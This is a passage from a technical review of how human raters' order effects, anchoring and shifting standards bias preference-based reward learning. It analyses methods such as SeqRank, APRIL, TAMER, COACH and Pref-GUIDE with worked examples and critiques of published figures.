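The psychologist Åke Hellström developed a general formula for unequal weights in research on how people compare simple stimuli, such as the lengths of lines. Without its scale factor and its constant for other biases, the sensation-weighting model is

d = [s₁v₁ + (1 − s₁)R] − [s₂v₂ + (1 − s₂)R],

where d is how far the first item seems to be ahead of the second, v₁ and v₂ are their values, and s₁ and s₂ are their weights. R is the reference level, a neutral point that a person forms from experience. An item with a weight of 1 makes an impression equal to its own value. With a weight between 0 and 1, the impression lies between the item's value and R.

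For two items of equal value v, the formula reduces to

d = (s₁ − s₂)(v − R).

If the first item has the smaller weight, it seems worse than an equally good second item when both are above R, and better when both are below. Listeners in a 1967 music experiment showed this pattern, tending to prefer the second of two pleasant excerpts but the first of two unpleasant ones. With weights of 0.6 and 1 and R at zero, the formula gives the same leads as the robot example, provided v counts only each clip's unique features.

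Unlike feature matching, this model predicts an effect for identical clips. The effects for good and bad clips could cancel, so a designer who showed raters the same clip twice would have to analyse good and bad clips separately to detect them.

The first item might have the smaller weight because it has partly faded from memory, much as *When the best appears to be saved for last* proposes. But the students who completed sentences in Stockholm gave more weight to the first item, which the sentence directed them to examine.

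In king of the hill, the incumbent is usually better than most clips the rater has seen, and therefore above R. If the rater watches the incumbent first and gives it less weight than the challenger, the challenger gains. This would work against choice inertia, so the two biases could partly cancel out in the overall win rate.

### Why the constant item should come first

Order can also affect how well people tell two items apart. In one experiment, 24 listeners heard two bursts of noise and said which was longer. One burst, the standard, always lasted 500 milliseconds, and the other lasted between 400 and 600. The researchers measured each listener's threshold, the difference an unbiased person needs to be right 75 per cent of the time. The average threshold was 53 milliseconds when the standard came first and 104 when it came second.

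A second experiment tested 24 new participants with discs on a screen. The thresholds were 98 milliseconds when the standard came first and 207 when it came second. In the noise experiment, a listener with the average threshold would correctly identify a burst 100 milliseconds longer than the standard about 89 per cent of the time if the standard came first, but only 74 per cent if it came second.

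Unequal weights can explain this. Suppose the first burst has a weight of 0.5 and the second has a weight of 1. An extra 100 milliseconds then counts as 100 in the second burst but only 50 in the first. The participants' thresholds roughly doubled, as expected from these weights.

The internal reference model, a special case of Hellström's, adds a rule for how R changes. On each trial, the person blends the first item with the old reference level:

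new R = s₁v₁ + (1 − s₁) × old R.

The person then compares the second item with the new R. R settles at the standard's value if the standard always comes first, but it keeps changing if the varying item comes first, so the previous trial affects the next answer. Both experiments showed this carry-over when the varying item came first, but no clear sign of it when the standard did.

This suggests that a rater who sees the same reference clip repeatedly should see it before the new clip each time. Balancing the two orders would cancel a constant bias towards one position but would not recover the information lost when the reference comes second. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the noise data would give a gap about half as large in that order as in the other.

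The advantage may not carry over fully to video clips. Some participants showed little difference between the orders, and experiments with very brief stimuli and short gaps have found the reverse. Durations also differ in only one respect, and participants learned the right answer after every trial. Striewe notes that research on judgments of similarity and contrast has given inconsistent results on the order of standard and target.

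### When the reference level moves

A fixed reference clip does not guarantee a fixed standard. With weights of 0.5 for the reference clip and 1 for the new clip, Hellström's formula puts the new clip ahead by

lead = v(new) − 0.5v(reference) − 0.5R.

If R has settled at the value of the reference clip, this equals the true difference between the two clips. But the new clips might also shift R. If the agent improved during training and R rose by 2 as a result, a new clip that previously had an even chance against the reference would be behind by 1 log-odds and win only 27 per cent of the time. The reward model would then learn too low a value for later clips.

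We can't tell from the experiments whether this happens. In simulations, the version of the internal reference model in which R absorbs both items made virtually the same predictions as the version in which it absorbs only the first. In the laboratory, the varying items were spread evenly around the standard and did not get longer over the session. But an agent's clips usually improve, so the two versions could predict quite different answers in reward learning. A designer could check by repeating an early comparison with the reference later in the session.

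Showing the reference only once, at the start, is even riskier. In a 1998 experiment by Lages and Treisman, people first saw a standard pattern of stripes, then judged whether each new pattern was finer or coarser. After a fine pattern, the next one had to be finer than it otherwise would to seem equal to the standard, which is a contrast effect from the previous item. The judgments of a rater who sees one example clip in the instructions might drift in the same way.

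### Anchoring on a number

A reference can also be a number. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated anchoring in 1974 with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from the anchor and adjust too little.

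Mussweiler and Strack later proposed selective accessibility, which works like the similarity search that Mussweiler used to explain assimilation between athletes. People answer the first question by considering whether the anchor might be correct. This brings supporting evidence to mind, and that evidence influences their estimate.

Frederick and Mochon proposed a different explanation, scale distortion, in 2012. They argued that the anchor changes how people use the scale, not what they think of the item. In one of their experiments, people who had just estimated a wolf's weight in pounds gave a lower figure for a giraffe than people who had not. A thousand pounds may seem like more after one has thought about a wolf's weight. The effect did not appear when people judged the giraffe's weight on a different scale.

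The two explanations have different consequences for reward learning. If an anchor changes what a rater believes about a clip, it could also change a later choice between that clip and another, but if it changes only how the rater uses the scale, the choice should stay the same. Both explanations could be true in different tasks, and the wolf experiment is evidence for the second explanation only where people answer in familiar units.

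Basic anchoring replicates very well. The Many Labs project of 2014 tried to replicate 13 effects in 36 samples, with more than 6,000 participants. Its four anchoring questions, on subjects such as the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago, all produced larger effects than the original research. In 2020, Shanks, Barbieri-Hermitte and Vadillo repeated experiments on incidental anchors, which are numbers people merely see in passing, and found little or no effect. A score elsewhere on the screen may therefore bias a rater less than one the rater has to agree or disagree with.

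### Does it matter when the anchor appears?

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, tested whether an anchor has more influence when people see it before or after relevant information. They recruited 312 people online and analysed the answers of 289. Each person made eight estimates, including the length of the Nile and the top speed of a penguin. Before each estimate, one group saw the anchor and then some background information, while the other group saw the background first. Wu and colleagues preregistered the study, though they share the plan only on request.

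The anchoring score is the distance between the estimate and the anchor divided by the distance between the true value and the anchor. A score of 0 means that the person repeated the anchor, so lower scores mean stronger anchoring. The average score was 0.51 (SD 0.20) when the anchor came first and 0.68 (SD 0.23) when it came after the background.

Wu and colleagues report an effect size of 0.52 standard deviations, but this doesn't match their other figures. The difference between the means is 0.17 and the pooled standard deviation is about 0.216, which gives an effect size of 0.79. Their test statistic, t = 6.42, implies about 0.76 if the groups were equal in size. Both values are above the reported confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.68.

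The reported Bayes factor, a measure of how strongly the data favour an effect over no effect, is 847. That roughly fits an effect of 0.52, whereas a t of 6.42 would give a Bayes factor in the millions. At least one set of figures must be wrong, and the published results don't show which. In both sets, the earlier anchor had more influence.

The discrepancy also affects the theory that the study was meant to test. Wu and colleagues had used a formula fitted to anchoring in language models to predict a human effect between 0.35 and 0.55. An effect of 0.52 is within that range, but 0.79 is well above it. Even a successful prediction would have been weak evidence for the theory, because most of the predicted size comes from a constant calibrated on earlier anchoring research. With the values they give, the formula produces an asymmetry of only about 0.05, and the constant has to be between about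 7 and 11 to bring that into the predicted range.

Wu and colleagues argue that early information has more influence because people process information in sequence. They point out that the later anchor would have had the stronger effect if the most recent information dominated. But people who read the background first could also have formed an estimate before they saw the anchor, so the anchor would have influenced them less. Selective accessibility is another possible explanation, since an early anchor could affect which parts of the background people notice.

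In a second experiment, 175 people made estimates while remembering a two-digit or six-digit number. The advantage of the earlier anchor was larger with six digits. It also appeared to be larger among people with poor working memory (0.61 standard deviations) than among those with good working memory (0.24). But each of these groups had only 58 people, and each person saw the anchor in only one position. The margin of error for each group should therefore be about 0.5 standard deviations, more than twice what Wu and colleagues report, and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

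### Choices and numerical estimates

The direction of comparison and unequal weights can change which of two items a person prefers, so both matter for any query that compares a new clip with a reference. The evidence for presenting the standard first also comes from choices between two items, but those choices had a correct answer, and a preference between clips may not.

Participants in the anchoring experiments described here gave numerical estimates, so the results are most relevant when a rater scores a single clip after considering someone else's score, or marks on an eight-point scale how much better one answer is than another. In the second case, an anchor might change how strong a preference the rater reports without changing which answer the rater prefers. Recording only the preferred answer would then remove most of the distortion, as it does with calibration.

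The large effects in anchoring experiments come from numeric anchors, but the incumbent clip in a king-of-the-hill query normally comes without a number. Those effects are therefore a poor guide to how strongly an incumbent will influence a rater's choice.

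## SeqRank: comparing each new attempt with the best so far

An incumbent has no numerical score, but a rater has already chosen it over another clip. Software can use that earlier choice to get more than one label from each answer. SeqRank, the 2023 method of Hwang and colleagues, is built on this idea, and a method called APRIL used the same kind of query eleven years earlier.

### APRIL

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) wanted to train swarms of robots. A designer may know how the swarm should behave as a group but not what reward to give each robot. In their method, APRIL, the robot demonstrates a behaviour, and an expert says whether it is better than the best demonstration so far. The robot uses the answer to choose its next demonstration.

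The software describes each demonstration by a list u, the share of time the robot spent in each of its typical combinations of sensor readings and movements. The value of a demonstration is w · u, a weighted sum of those shares. Each answer adds the constraint

w · u(winner) − w · u(loser) ≥ 1,

and the program looks for small weights that break these constraints as little as possible. To choose the next demonstration, it looks for a behaviour x with a high average value of

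max(w · u(x), w · u(best so far))

over all the weights that fit the answers. This favours behaviours that might turn out much better than the current best.

If C beats B by at least 1 and B beats A by at least 1, the weights must score C at least 2 above A, even though nobody compared the two. APRIL therefore already relied on transitivity without listing the extra pairs.

Akrour and colleagues tested the method on two simulated problems, driving a car up a mountain and choosing doses of a cancer drug. After about 15 comparisons, it performed as well as inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from an expert's demonstration. No person made the comparisons. In the cancer problem, for example, a program always preferred the treatment that ended with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity. The tests included random variation in how patients responded but no wrong answers, and Akrour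 and colleagues left the effect of wrong answers to future work.

### How SeqRank builds its tree

Hwang and colleagues call the incumbent the defender. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The software draws clips at random from a store of the agent's past behaviour.
2. A person compares the first two clips.
3. For each later question, the software picks a defender from the clips already shown and a challenger from those not yet shown.
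4. After N answers, the software adds every pair it can infer by transitivity and updates the reward model.

In the newest-against-previous version, which Hwang and colleagues call sequential pairwise comparison, the defender is the previous clip. In the king-of-the-hill version, which they call root pairwise comparison, the defender is the best clip so far.

The king-of-the-hill version stores the answers as a tree with the incumbent at the top. A losing challenger goes directly below the incumbent. If the challenger wins, it goes to the top, and the old incumbent moves down with everything below it. The software then treats each clip as better than all the clips below it.

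Hwang and colleagues illustrate this with ten clips whose true rewards, in order of arrival, are 2, 5, 1, 8, 6, 4, 3, 7, 9 and 10. I​f each clip goes by its reward, clip 5 replaces clip 2 and then beats clip 1. Clip 8 replaces clip 5 and beats clips 6, 4, 3 and 7. Finally, clip 9 replaces clip 8, and clip 10 replaces clip 9. The tree contains these pairs:

| Clip | Clips below it | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
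| 10 | All the others | 9 |
| 9 | 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 8 |
| 8 | 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 2, 1 | 2 |

Nine answers have produced 26 labelled pairs, 17 of them inferred. Comparing each new clip with the previous one instead gives 15 pairs from the same ten clips, because the software can then infer a pair only within an unbroken rise or fall, such as 3, 7, 9, 10.

### How many pairs to expect

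The example is a favourable one. To find the average for clips in random order, consider the nth clip to arrive. It has a 1 in n chance of being the best so far. If it is, it goes above all n − 1 earlier clips and creates n − 1 pairs. Otherwise, it creates only one pair, with the incumbent. The expected number of new pairs is

(1/n)(n − 1) + ((n − 1)/n) × 1 = 2 − 2/n.

Adding this up over M clips gives the formula that Hwang and colleagues prove:

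expected pairs = 2(M − 1 − 1/2 − 1/3 − … − 1/M).

Ten clips yield about 14 pairs, or 1.57 per answer. The yield approaches the advertised 2 pairs per answer only as the series grows long.

| Answers | Independent pairs | Newest against previous | King of the hill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1.34 | 1.57 |
| 50 | 1 | 1.38 | 1.86 |
| 200 | 1 | 1.39 | 1.95 |
| Limit | 1 | 1.39 | 2 |

The two terms in the calculation are equal, so half of the expected pairs come from successions, when a challenger replaces the incumbent. In a series of 200 accurate answers, a challenger should win only about five times, yet those five answers account for about half of the 390 labels. A bias that affects successions can therefore do a lot of damage.

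A high yield of pairs also doesn't mean the answers are good. Someone who always chose the newer clip would produce the maximum of N(N + 1)/2 pairs, each favouring the newer of its two clips, while someone who always kept the first clip would produce only N.

### Results with simulated answers

Hwang and colleagues added SeqRank to an existing reward-learning algorithm and tested it on eleven simulated robot tasks, using 200 to 40,000 answers per task. They gave each method the same number of answers and ran it ten times.

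| Tasks | Independent pairs | Newest against previous | King of the hill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five movement tasks, average reward | 409 | 452 | 528 |
| Six manipulation tasks, average success | 65.7% | 66.5% | 82.1% |

Hwang and colleagues report gains of 29 and 25 per cent for king of the hill over independent pairs. One task, a four-legged robot learning to walk, accounts for 63 per cent of the total gain in movement. Without it, that gain falls from 29 to 13 per cent.

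The results also varied widely between runs. The difference exceeded two standard errors in only two of the eleven tasks, the four-legged walk and a hopping task. But king of the hill did better in all eleven, which would be very unlikely if it had no advantage.

In a further test, a real robot arm learned to place a block at a target. After 800 answers, it succeeded 34 per cent of the time with independent pairs, 41 per cent when each new attempt was compared with the previous one, and 51 per cent when each was compared with the best so far. The reward model's accuracy rose in the same order, from 76 to 81 to 85 per cent.

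The ranked-list design in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* later had a higher average success rate than SeqRank after 500 answers, 75 per cent against 62 per cent. However, the paper gives SeqRank's expected yield as 1.39, so it probably tested the version that compares each new attempt with the previous one. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the king-of-the-hill version performs.

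### Answers without mistakes

In the main simulations, the rater was a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward, regardless of earlier comparisons or which clip was the incumbent. Every pair inferred from its choices was therefore also correct. The experiments measured the benefit of extra labels without the harm that wrong ones could cause, and they did not test for order effects.

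The mathematical guarantees have the same limitation. Hwang and colleagues recognise that pairs from one tree are not independent, since many share a clip. They prove that the reward model's error on its training pairs still approaches its error on new pairs as training continues. But they assume that every answer agrees with the true reward, so the proof does not account for mistakes shared across pairs.

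According to *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), people's labels contradicted the true reward in 60 per cent of pairs in one set of robot-hand data and 55 per cent in another. Random labels would contradict it only about half the time, so the people may have been judging something other than that reward. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites research in which Bradley–Terry reward models deteriorated once more than 10 per cent of labels were wrong.

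Designs that infer extra pairs can withstand some random error. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in a lever-pulling task, the ranked list with 30 per cent of answers reversed at random still did better than independent pairs with no errors. The test did not include SeqRank.

Resistance to random error may not help against an order effect, which is not random. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) examined errors that depend on what a clip contains. In some of their tests, such errors seriously reduced the performance of a leading method designed to cope with noise. They did not study order, but a bias against new clips would be an error of this kind if new clips looked different from old ones.

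### The study with people

Hwang and colleagues also asked 35 people to train a simulated cheetah to run fast. Five trained it from scratch with 200 answers each. The other 30 gave 20 answers each to adjust a model that had already learned from simulated answers.

Both SeqRank versions again did better than independent pairs. For the models trained from scratch, the reward was 48 per cent higher with king of the hill and 39 per cent higher with newest against previous. Those figures come from only five people, so the difference between the two versions could easily be due to chance.

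Participants also rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, giving higher scores to less stressful methods. The averages were 2.20 for independent pairs, 3.00 for newest against previous and 3.93 for king of the hill. Participants said comparing each clip with their favourite was convenient. This fits the argument in Hwang and colleagues' conference slides that the chained designs give people fewer clips to remember.

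But a convenient comparison is not necessarily accurate. Knowing the current favourite well might help people notice how a new clip differs from it, but keeping the favourite might also be less tiring. Satisfaction scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

The task may also have left little room for bias. On their project page, Hwang and colleagues report that participants' most important criterion was how far the cheetah moved, which is easy to see. Baseball umpires showed much less order bias on obvious pitches than on borderline ones, so raters might show more bias when judging style or smoothness than distance.

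### How one wrong answer spreads

The effect of a mistake depends on which clip wrongly wins. Suppose that, in the ten-clip example, the rater wrongly prefers clip 8 to clip 9. Clip 9 drops out, and clip 8 stays until clip 10 replaces it. The tree now has 19 pairs, of which only "8 beats 9" is false. The main damage is that the software no longer learns that clip 9 is better than clip 8 or any of the seven clips below it.

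Suppose the rater answers that question correctly but earlier wrongly prefers clip 6 to clip 8. Clip 8 moves down the tree with its whole branch. Clip 6 then beats clips 4 and 3 but loses to clip 7, so the software infers that clip 7 is also better than clip 8. Two of the tree's 35 pairs are now false: "6 beats 8" and "7 beats 8". Any clip that later beats a wrongly promoted clip is also counted as beating the clip that should have kept its place.

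A larger mistake affects more rankings. If clip 3 wrongly beats clip 8, it also ranks above clips 4, 5 and 6, which clip 8 had already beaten or outranked. Clip 7 then replaces clip 3 as the best so far and is wrongly ranked above clip 8.

| Mistake | Labelled pairs | False pairs | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 0 | 0% |
| 9 loses to 8 | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 6 beats 8 | 35 | 2 | 6% |
| 3 beats 8 | 37 | 5 | 14% |

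One wrong answer in nine is 11 per cent. In the two milder cases, inference lowers the share of false labels below that, because most of the inferred pairs are still correct. Large mistakes do more damage, but they should be less common if raters notice large differences more easily.

The two biases therefore have different effects. A rater who favours incumbents will mostly make mistakes like rejecting clip 9, which produce few false labels but also few labels overall. A rater who favours newcomers will make mistakes like promoting clip 6, which produce more labels and let the errors spread. Since the software weights direct and inferred pairs equally in the loss, the rater who favours newcomers also has more influence on the reward model.

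### Adding an advantage for the incumbent

A small extension of the Bradley–Terry model can represent either bias. If b is the incumbent's advantage, the log-odds that it wins are

v(incumbent) − v(challenger) + b.

A positive b favours the incumbent and a negative b favours the challenger. The term is Davidson and Beaver's order term, applied to a clip's role instead of its position on the screen. SeqRank's reward model has no such term.

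To see what happens when a model ignores b, suppose many people answer the nine questions from the example, always with the same clips in the same roles. (In a real session, the next question would depend on the previous answer.) If the program gives each clip its own value and fits only the direct answers, it can match all nine win rates exactly.

When clip 9 challenges clip 8, the log-odds in favour of clip 9 are v(9) − v(8) − b. The program treats this as the difference in value, so it understates clip 9's lead by b. The same happens at every succession, so after m successions the program has understated the final incumbent's lead over the first clip by m × b.

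In the example, the incumbents are clips 2, 5, 8, 9 and 10, so there are four successions. If b is 0.4, clip 10 ends up 1.6 too low relative to clip 2.

Clips that lose their only comparison are also affected. Let k be the number of comparisons that link a clip to the first clip in the tree. The fitted value is then

fitted v = v − k × b,

if the first clip keeps its true value. The table uses the rewards in the example as true values and sets b at 0.4.

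| Clips | k | Amount lost | Fitted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.4 | 4.6 |
| 1, 8 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2, 7.2 |
| 6, 4, 3, 7, 9 | 3 | 1.2 | 4.8, 2.8, 1.8, 5.8, 7.8 |
| 10 | 4 | 1.6 | 8.4 |

Most clips keep their rank, but clip 3 falls below clip 2. Both are poor clips, and clip 3 loses more only because it arrived after the best clip so far had been replaced twice.

The total loss depends on how often the incumbent changes. With 200 accurate answers about clips in random order, the incumbent should change about five times, so with a b of 0.4 the last incumbent would lose about 2 log-odds. If the clips arrived in the order in which a steadily improving agent produced them, nearly every challenger could win, and the loss would be far greater. SeqRank helps protect against this by drawing clips at random from stored behaviour.

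As with the bias that builds up in newest-against-previous comparisons, a neural reward model would learn these penalties only to the extent that later incumbents look different from earlier ones. Those differences are often the improvements a designer wants to reward, such as a longer stride or a steadier landing. A positive b would make the model underestimate the value of these improvements, and a negative b would make it overestimate it.

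### Why the answers may not reveal the advantage

In a tree where each clip has its own value and each pair keeps the same roles, it is impossible to correct for b by estimating it along with the clips' values, however many people answer.

Ten clips have nine differences in value, and b is a tenth unknown. The nine comparisons provide only nine win rates. For any other advantage b*, we can set

v* = v + k × (b* − b).

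A challenger's k is always one higher than the k of the incumbent it meets. The difference v*(incumbent) − v*(challenger) is therefore lower than the true difference by b* − b, and using b* in place of b adds that amount back. The two sets of values therefore predict the same answers to every question. Setting b* = 0 gives the biased values in the table. Inferred pairs don't help distinguish the two sets, because the software computes them from the same nine answers.

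Reversing the roles in one pair solves the problem. Suppose clip A wins 69 per cent of its comparisons with clip B when A is the incumbent, but 50 per cent when B is. The log-odds for A are 0.8 in the first arrangement and 0 in the second, so

v(A) − v(B) + b = 0.8
v(A) − v(B) − b = 0.

Half the sum gives a difference in value of 0.4, and half the difference gives b = 0.4. If b is the same for every pair, one reversed pair is enough to correct the whole tree. Swapping the clips on the screen is not enough, because A would still be the previous winner.

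Comparing a new clip with both the incumbent and the previous incumbent would also provide the missing information, but only if the previous incumbent still had the same advantage over a new clip. It may not, because the rater has already rejected it.

In practice, a reward model doesn't give each clip a free value. It applies one function to all of them. If that function is a weighted sum of features f, the log-odds that the incumbent wins become

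w · [f(incumbent) − f(challenger)] + b,

and b is simply the constant term in a logistic regression. With enough varied comparisons, standard software can estimate it.

This works only because of the assumed form of the function. If every challenger runs exactly one unit faster than the incumbent it meets, a speed weight of 1 with b at 0.4 predicts the same answers as a speed weight of 0.6 with b at zero. Even if the speed differences vary, the estimate of b could be wrong if the true value of speed levels off but the model assumes a straight line. A flexible neural network avoids the straight-line assumption, but the closer it comes to giving every clip its own value, the less we can learn about b from the data.

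### Which biases king of the hill should inherit

Research on contests, wines and laboratory comparisons suggests several biases that should affect king-of-the-hill queries, and they don't all favour the same clip.

| Tendency | Clip it should favour |
|---|---|
| Choice inertia, or liking a clip more after choosing it | Incumbent |
| Clearer memory of the newest clip | Challenger |
| More weight on the newest clip's distinctive features | Challenger if those features are good, incumbent if they are bad |
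| Expecting a run of identical answers to end | Challenger, after several wins for the incumbent |

Raters' expectation that a run must end could be especially troublesome. When clips appear in random order, the 40th is the best so far only one time in 40, so accurate answers contain long runs in which the previous best wins. A rater who starts to feel that a change is due will wrongly replace the best clip with a worse one, and this is the kind of mistake that spreads furthest.

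The extra weight on distinctive features could make b change sign during training, favouring the incumbent while most clips are bad and the challenger once most are good. A constant b would not capture this change.

If raters can replay both clips before answering, memory should matter less, and the most likely remaining bias is towards the incumbent. If they see the incumbent only once and must remember it, the challenger could have the advantage, as it may have had in the South Korean song contest. These predictions are inferences from other tasks, and finding out which role raters favour in SeqRank would require showing them the same clips in both roles.

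When each new clip is compared with the previous one instead of the best so far, the previous clip may have just lost its own comparison, so inertia should matter less. Carry-over and the extra weight on the newest clip remain, and a constant bias towards newer or older clips adds up at every step instead of only when a new clip becomes the best so far.

### Later designs

Several methods since SeqRank have kept some form of incumbent. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *FLIP*, point out that SeqRank can't link clips from different rounds of labelling, so their method joins the trees from those rounds into one. It switches between the joined tree and independent pairs, depending on which has worked better so far. Joining the trees should speed up learning, but if the incumbent were wrongly replaced in one round, the error would also affect labels in the next.

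The reward model can also select the incumbent. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025), the model selects the candidate it currently predicts to be best, allowing for its own uncertainty, and then selects a rival. The first candidate may never have appeared before, in which case the rater has no earlier choice to stick to.

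Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026), in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, adapt comparison-based tuning to systems with many settings. One of their methods collects preferences between the current settings and a series of nearby alternatives, and uses them to estimate which direction leads to improvement. A bias towards the current settings would make all the alternatives look worse, as if there were nothing left to improve. Their model assumes the same random error for both options and has no term for such a bias.

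*Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues, 2025) compares each new item with the previous one because the three operators who used the method to adjust a machine that makes plant-based meat had to judge each sample while it was warm. Each operator went through 30 rounds and could rate two samples as equally good. At the end, all three were satisfied with the recommended settings, and none found settings they liked better in a few further attempts.

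Letting people declare a tie handles differences too small to notice, but it doesn't correct a bias towards the newer sample. Erarslan and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the effects of presentation order and carry-over, both plausible when someone judges one warm sample after another.

Other recent methods don't use an incumbent. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, generate two new trajectories for every query. Raters might still favour whichever they see first, but neither has won before, so the software can show them in random order.

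## Robots and agents rated one attempt at a time

A robot learning in front of someone makes one attempt at a time. With streaming feedback, the person reacts to each attempt as it happens by pressing a button or moving a slider. They have no second clip to compare the attempt with, so they have to judge it against a standard from memory, which may rise if the robot is improving.

### TAMER and the moving target

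Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, trained agents using only a human trainer's approval and disapproval. Their program fits a model that predicts the trainer's feedback for each possible action, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. The agent doesn't plan ahead, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered an action's later effects. In Tetris, the agent cleared about 66 lines in its third game, compared with 5 for the best of four automatic methods at that point, though three of those four eventually cleared thousands.

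Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved. They called human reward a moving target and recommended learning methods that give recent feedback more weight. They repeated the conjecture in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), where they acknowledged that they had not tested it.

### The same step after good and bad behaviour

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) did test it, using a virtual dog. Online workers had to teach the dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. A "bad" dog walked through the green squares, an "alright" dog took a needlessly long route around them, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. The workers knew in advance which kind of dog they had. After every step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment)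 to 50 (reward).

Each dog actually followed a script. It walked the course twice in its usual way, then took the "alright" route on the third walk. The table shows the feedback for the first step of that third walk, a step that was the same for all the dogs.

| Behaviour on the first two walks | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

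Workers tended to reward the step if the dog had been bad and punish it otherwise. The scores they gave the bad dog clearly differed from those they gave each of the other two dogs, whose scores did not differ reliably from each other.

This is good evidence that feedback depends on earlier behaviour, but it doesn't show how quickly a standard shifts when raters have to notice the improvement themselves. The workers were also teaching the dog, so they may have punished a step to change its habits without thinking the step was bad in itself.

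Mathematical work often assumes that the probability of each score depends only on the attempt being scored. Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025) require this assumption in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* to prove that the average gap between the best policy and an agent scored after every attempt shrinks over time.

### COACH treats praise as relative

MacGlashan and colleagues built a training method, COACH, on the idea that feedback measures an action's advantage:

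advantage = value of the action − average value of what the agent usually does.

Suppose the route through the green is worth 2, the long way round 6 and the shortest route 9. The long way round then has an advantage of 4 for the bad dog, 0 for the alright dog and −3 for the good dog. The workers' feedback only partly fits this, because the alright dog should have received about zero but workers clearly punished it. They may have been comparing its route with the best one as well as with its own past behaviour, or losing patience with a repeated fault.

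COACH uses feedback to change the policy directly. Praise makes an action more likely and punishment makes it less likely, so a trainer can praise a familiar action less without undoing what the agent has learned. In TAMER, weaker praise can undo that learning. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a wheeled robot, giving it many quick rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, then teaching it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded this once, and the robot drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the model had predicted, so the prediction for staying still fell below the one for driving.

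The robot learned all five tested behaviours with COACH and three with TAMER, but the only trainer was one of the researchers. COACH also produces no reward model, so it can't supply feedback after the trainer leaves.

The amount of feedback trainers give can also depend on how well the agent performs. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes earlier work in which researchers made an agent perform worse whenever its trainer's feedback slowed. The trainers gave more feedback, but the agent ended up performing worse. Trainers also tend to give less feedback as training goes on, though MacGlashan and colleagues note that tiredness could explain this.

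Later versions of both methods learn from images. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to Minecraft. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine people spent 15 minutes training agents to play a bowling game, after practising for 10 minutes with an agent that the experimenters then reset. This practice might help trainers learn the range of performances before their feedback counts, but it can't stop their standards from rising afterwards.

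### Thirty attempts with a rising standard

To see what a rising standard does to a reward model, suppose a walking robot makes 30 attempts. Its speed is usually 1 on the first attempt, 2 on the second and so on, but on attempts 5 and 25 it walks at exactly the speed of attempt 15. The rater cares only about speed and gives each attempt the rating

rating = speed − average speed of the previous four attempts.

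At the start, the rater averages however many attempts there have been, and gives the very first attempt a zero.

| Attempt | Speed | Average of previous four | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 2.5 | +12.5 |
| 15 | 15 | 12.5 | +2.5 |
| 25 | 15 | 22.5 | −7.5 |
| 30 | 30 | 27.5 | +2.5 |

The same walk gets the highest rating of the session at attempt 5 and the lowest at attempt 25. A reward model that minimises squared error would give this speed the average of its three ratings, 2.5, and would give all the other speeds from 10 to 24 the same value. A straight line fitted to all 30 ratings rises by 0.13 points per unit of speed, although the rater values each unit at 1 point.

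Suppose the software uses the ratings only to decide which of two attempts was better, and compares only attempts at most two places apart. It correctly ranks attempt 5 above its slower neighbours and attempt 25 below its faster ones. If it compared ratings from the whole session, it would wrongly rank attempt 5 above attempt 30, which was twice as fast.

These short windows give 57 pairs, of which 17 have the right winner, 3 have the wrong one and 37 are ties. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these pairs, with reward proportional to speed, predicts that a walk faster by 10 has a 95 per cent chance of winning, while a walk faster by 1 has only a 57 per cent chance.

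The windows help mainly because two attempts were unusual. Without those two, every attempt from the fifth onwards would be rated 2.5, and all comparisons between those attempts would be ties. Short windows remove drift that is slow compared with the differences between neighbouring attempts, but they can't recover steady progress if the rater's standard rises just as fast.

### Windows of five seconds

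*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) applied this remedy to real ratings. Fifty people had each guided agents in three video games, using a continuous control to rate them for five or ten minutes per game. An earlier method, GUIDE, fitted a reward model directly to these ratings so that training could continue after the person stopped. Ji and Chen found cases where the same person had given very different ratings to nearly identical moments at least 100 time steps apart.

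They attribute this to changing standards, but careless or delayed responses would also produce inconsistent ratings. Separating the two causes would require checking whether similar moments received more similar ratings when they were close together in time.

Ji and Chen's method compares ratings only within windows of ten, each of which covers five seconds and yields 45 pairs. It counts a pair as a tie if the ratings differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale. With feedback from the 15 people who did best on cognitive tests, agents trained this way did better than GUIDE's in all three games. Removing the windows lowered performance, which is the most direct evidence that the windows themselves help. With feedback from all 50 people, however, the method did slightly worse than GUIDE in one game, a treasure hunt.

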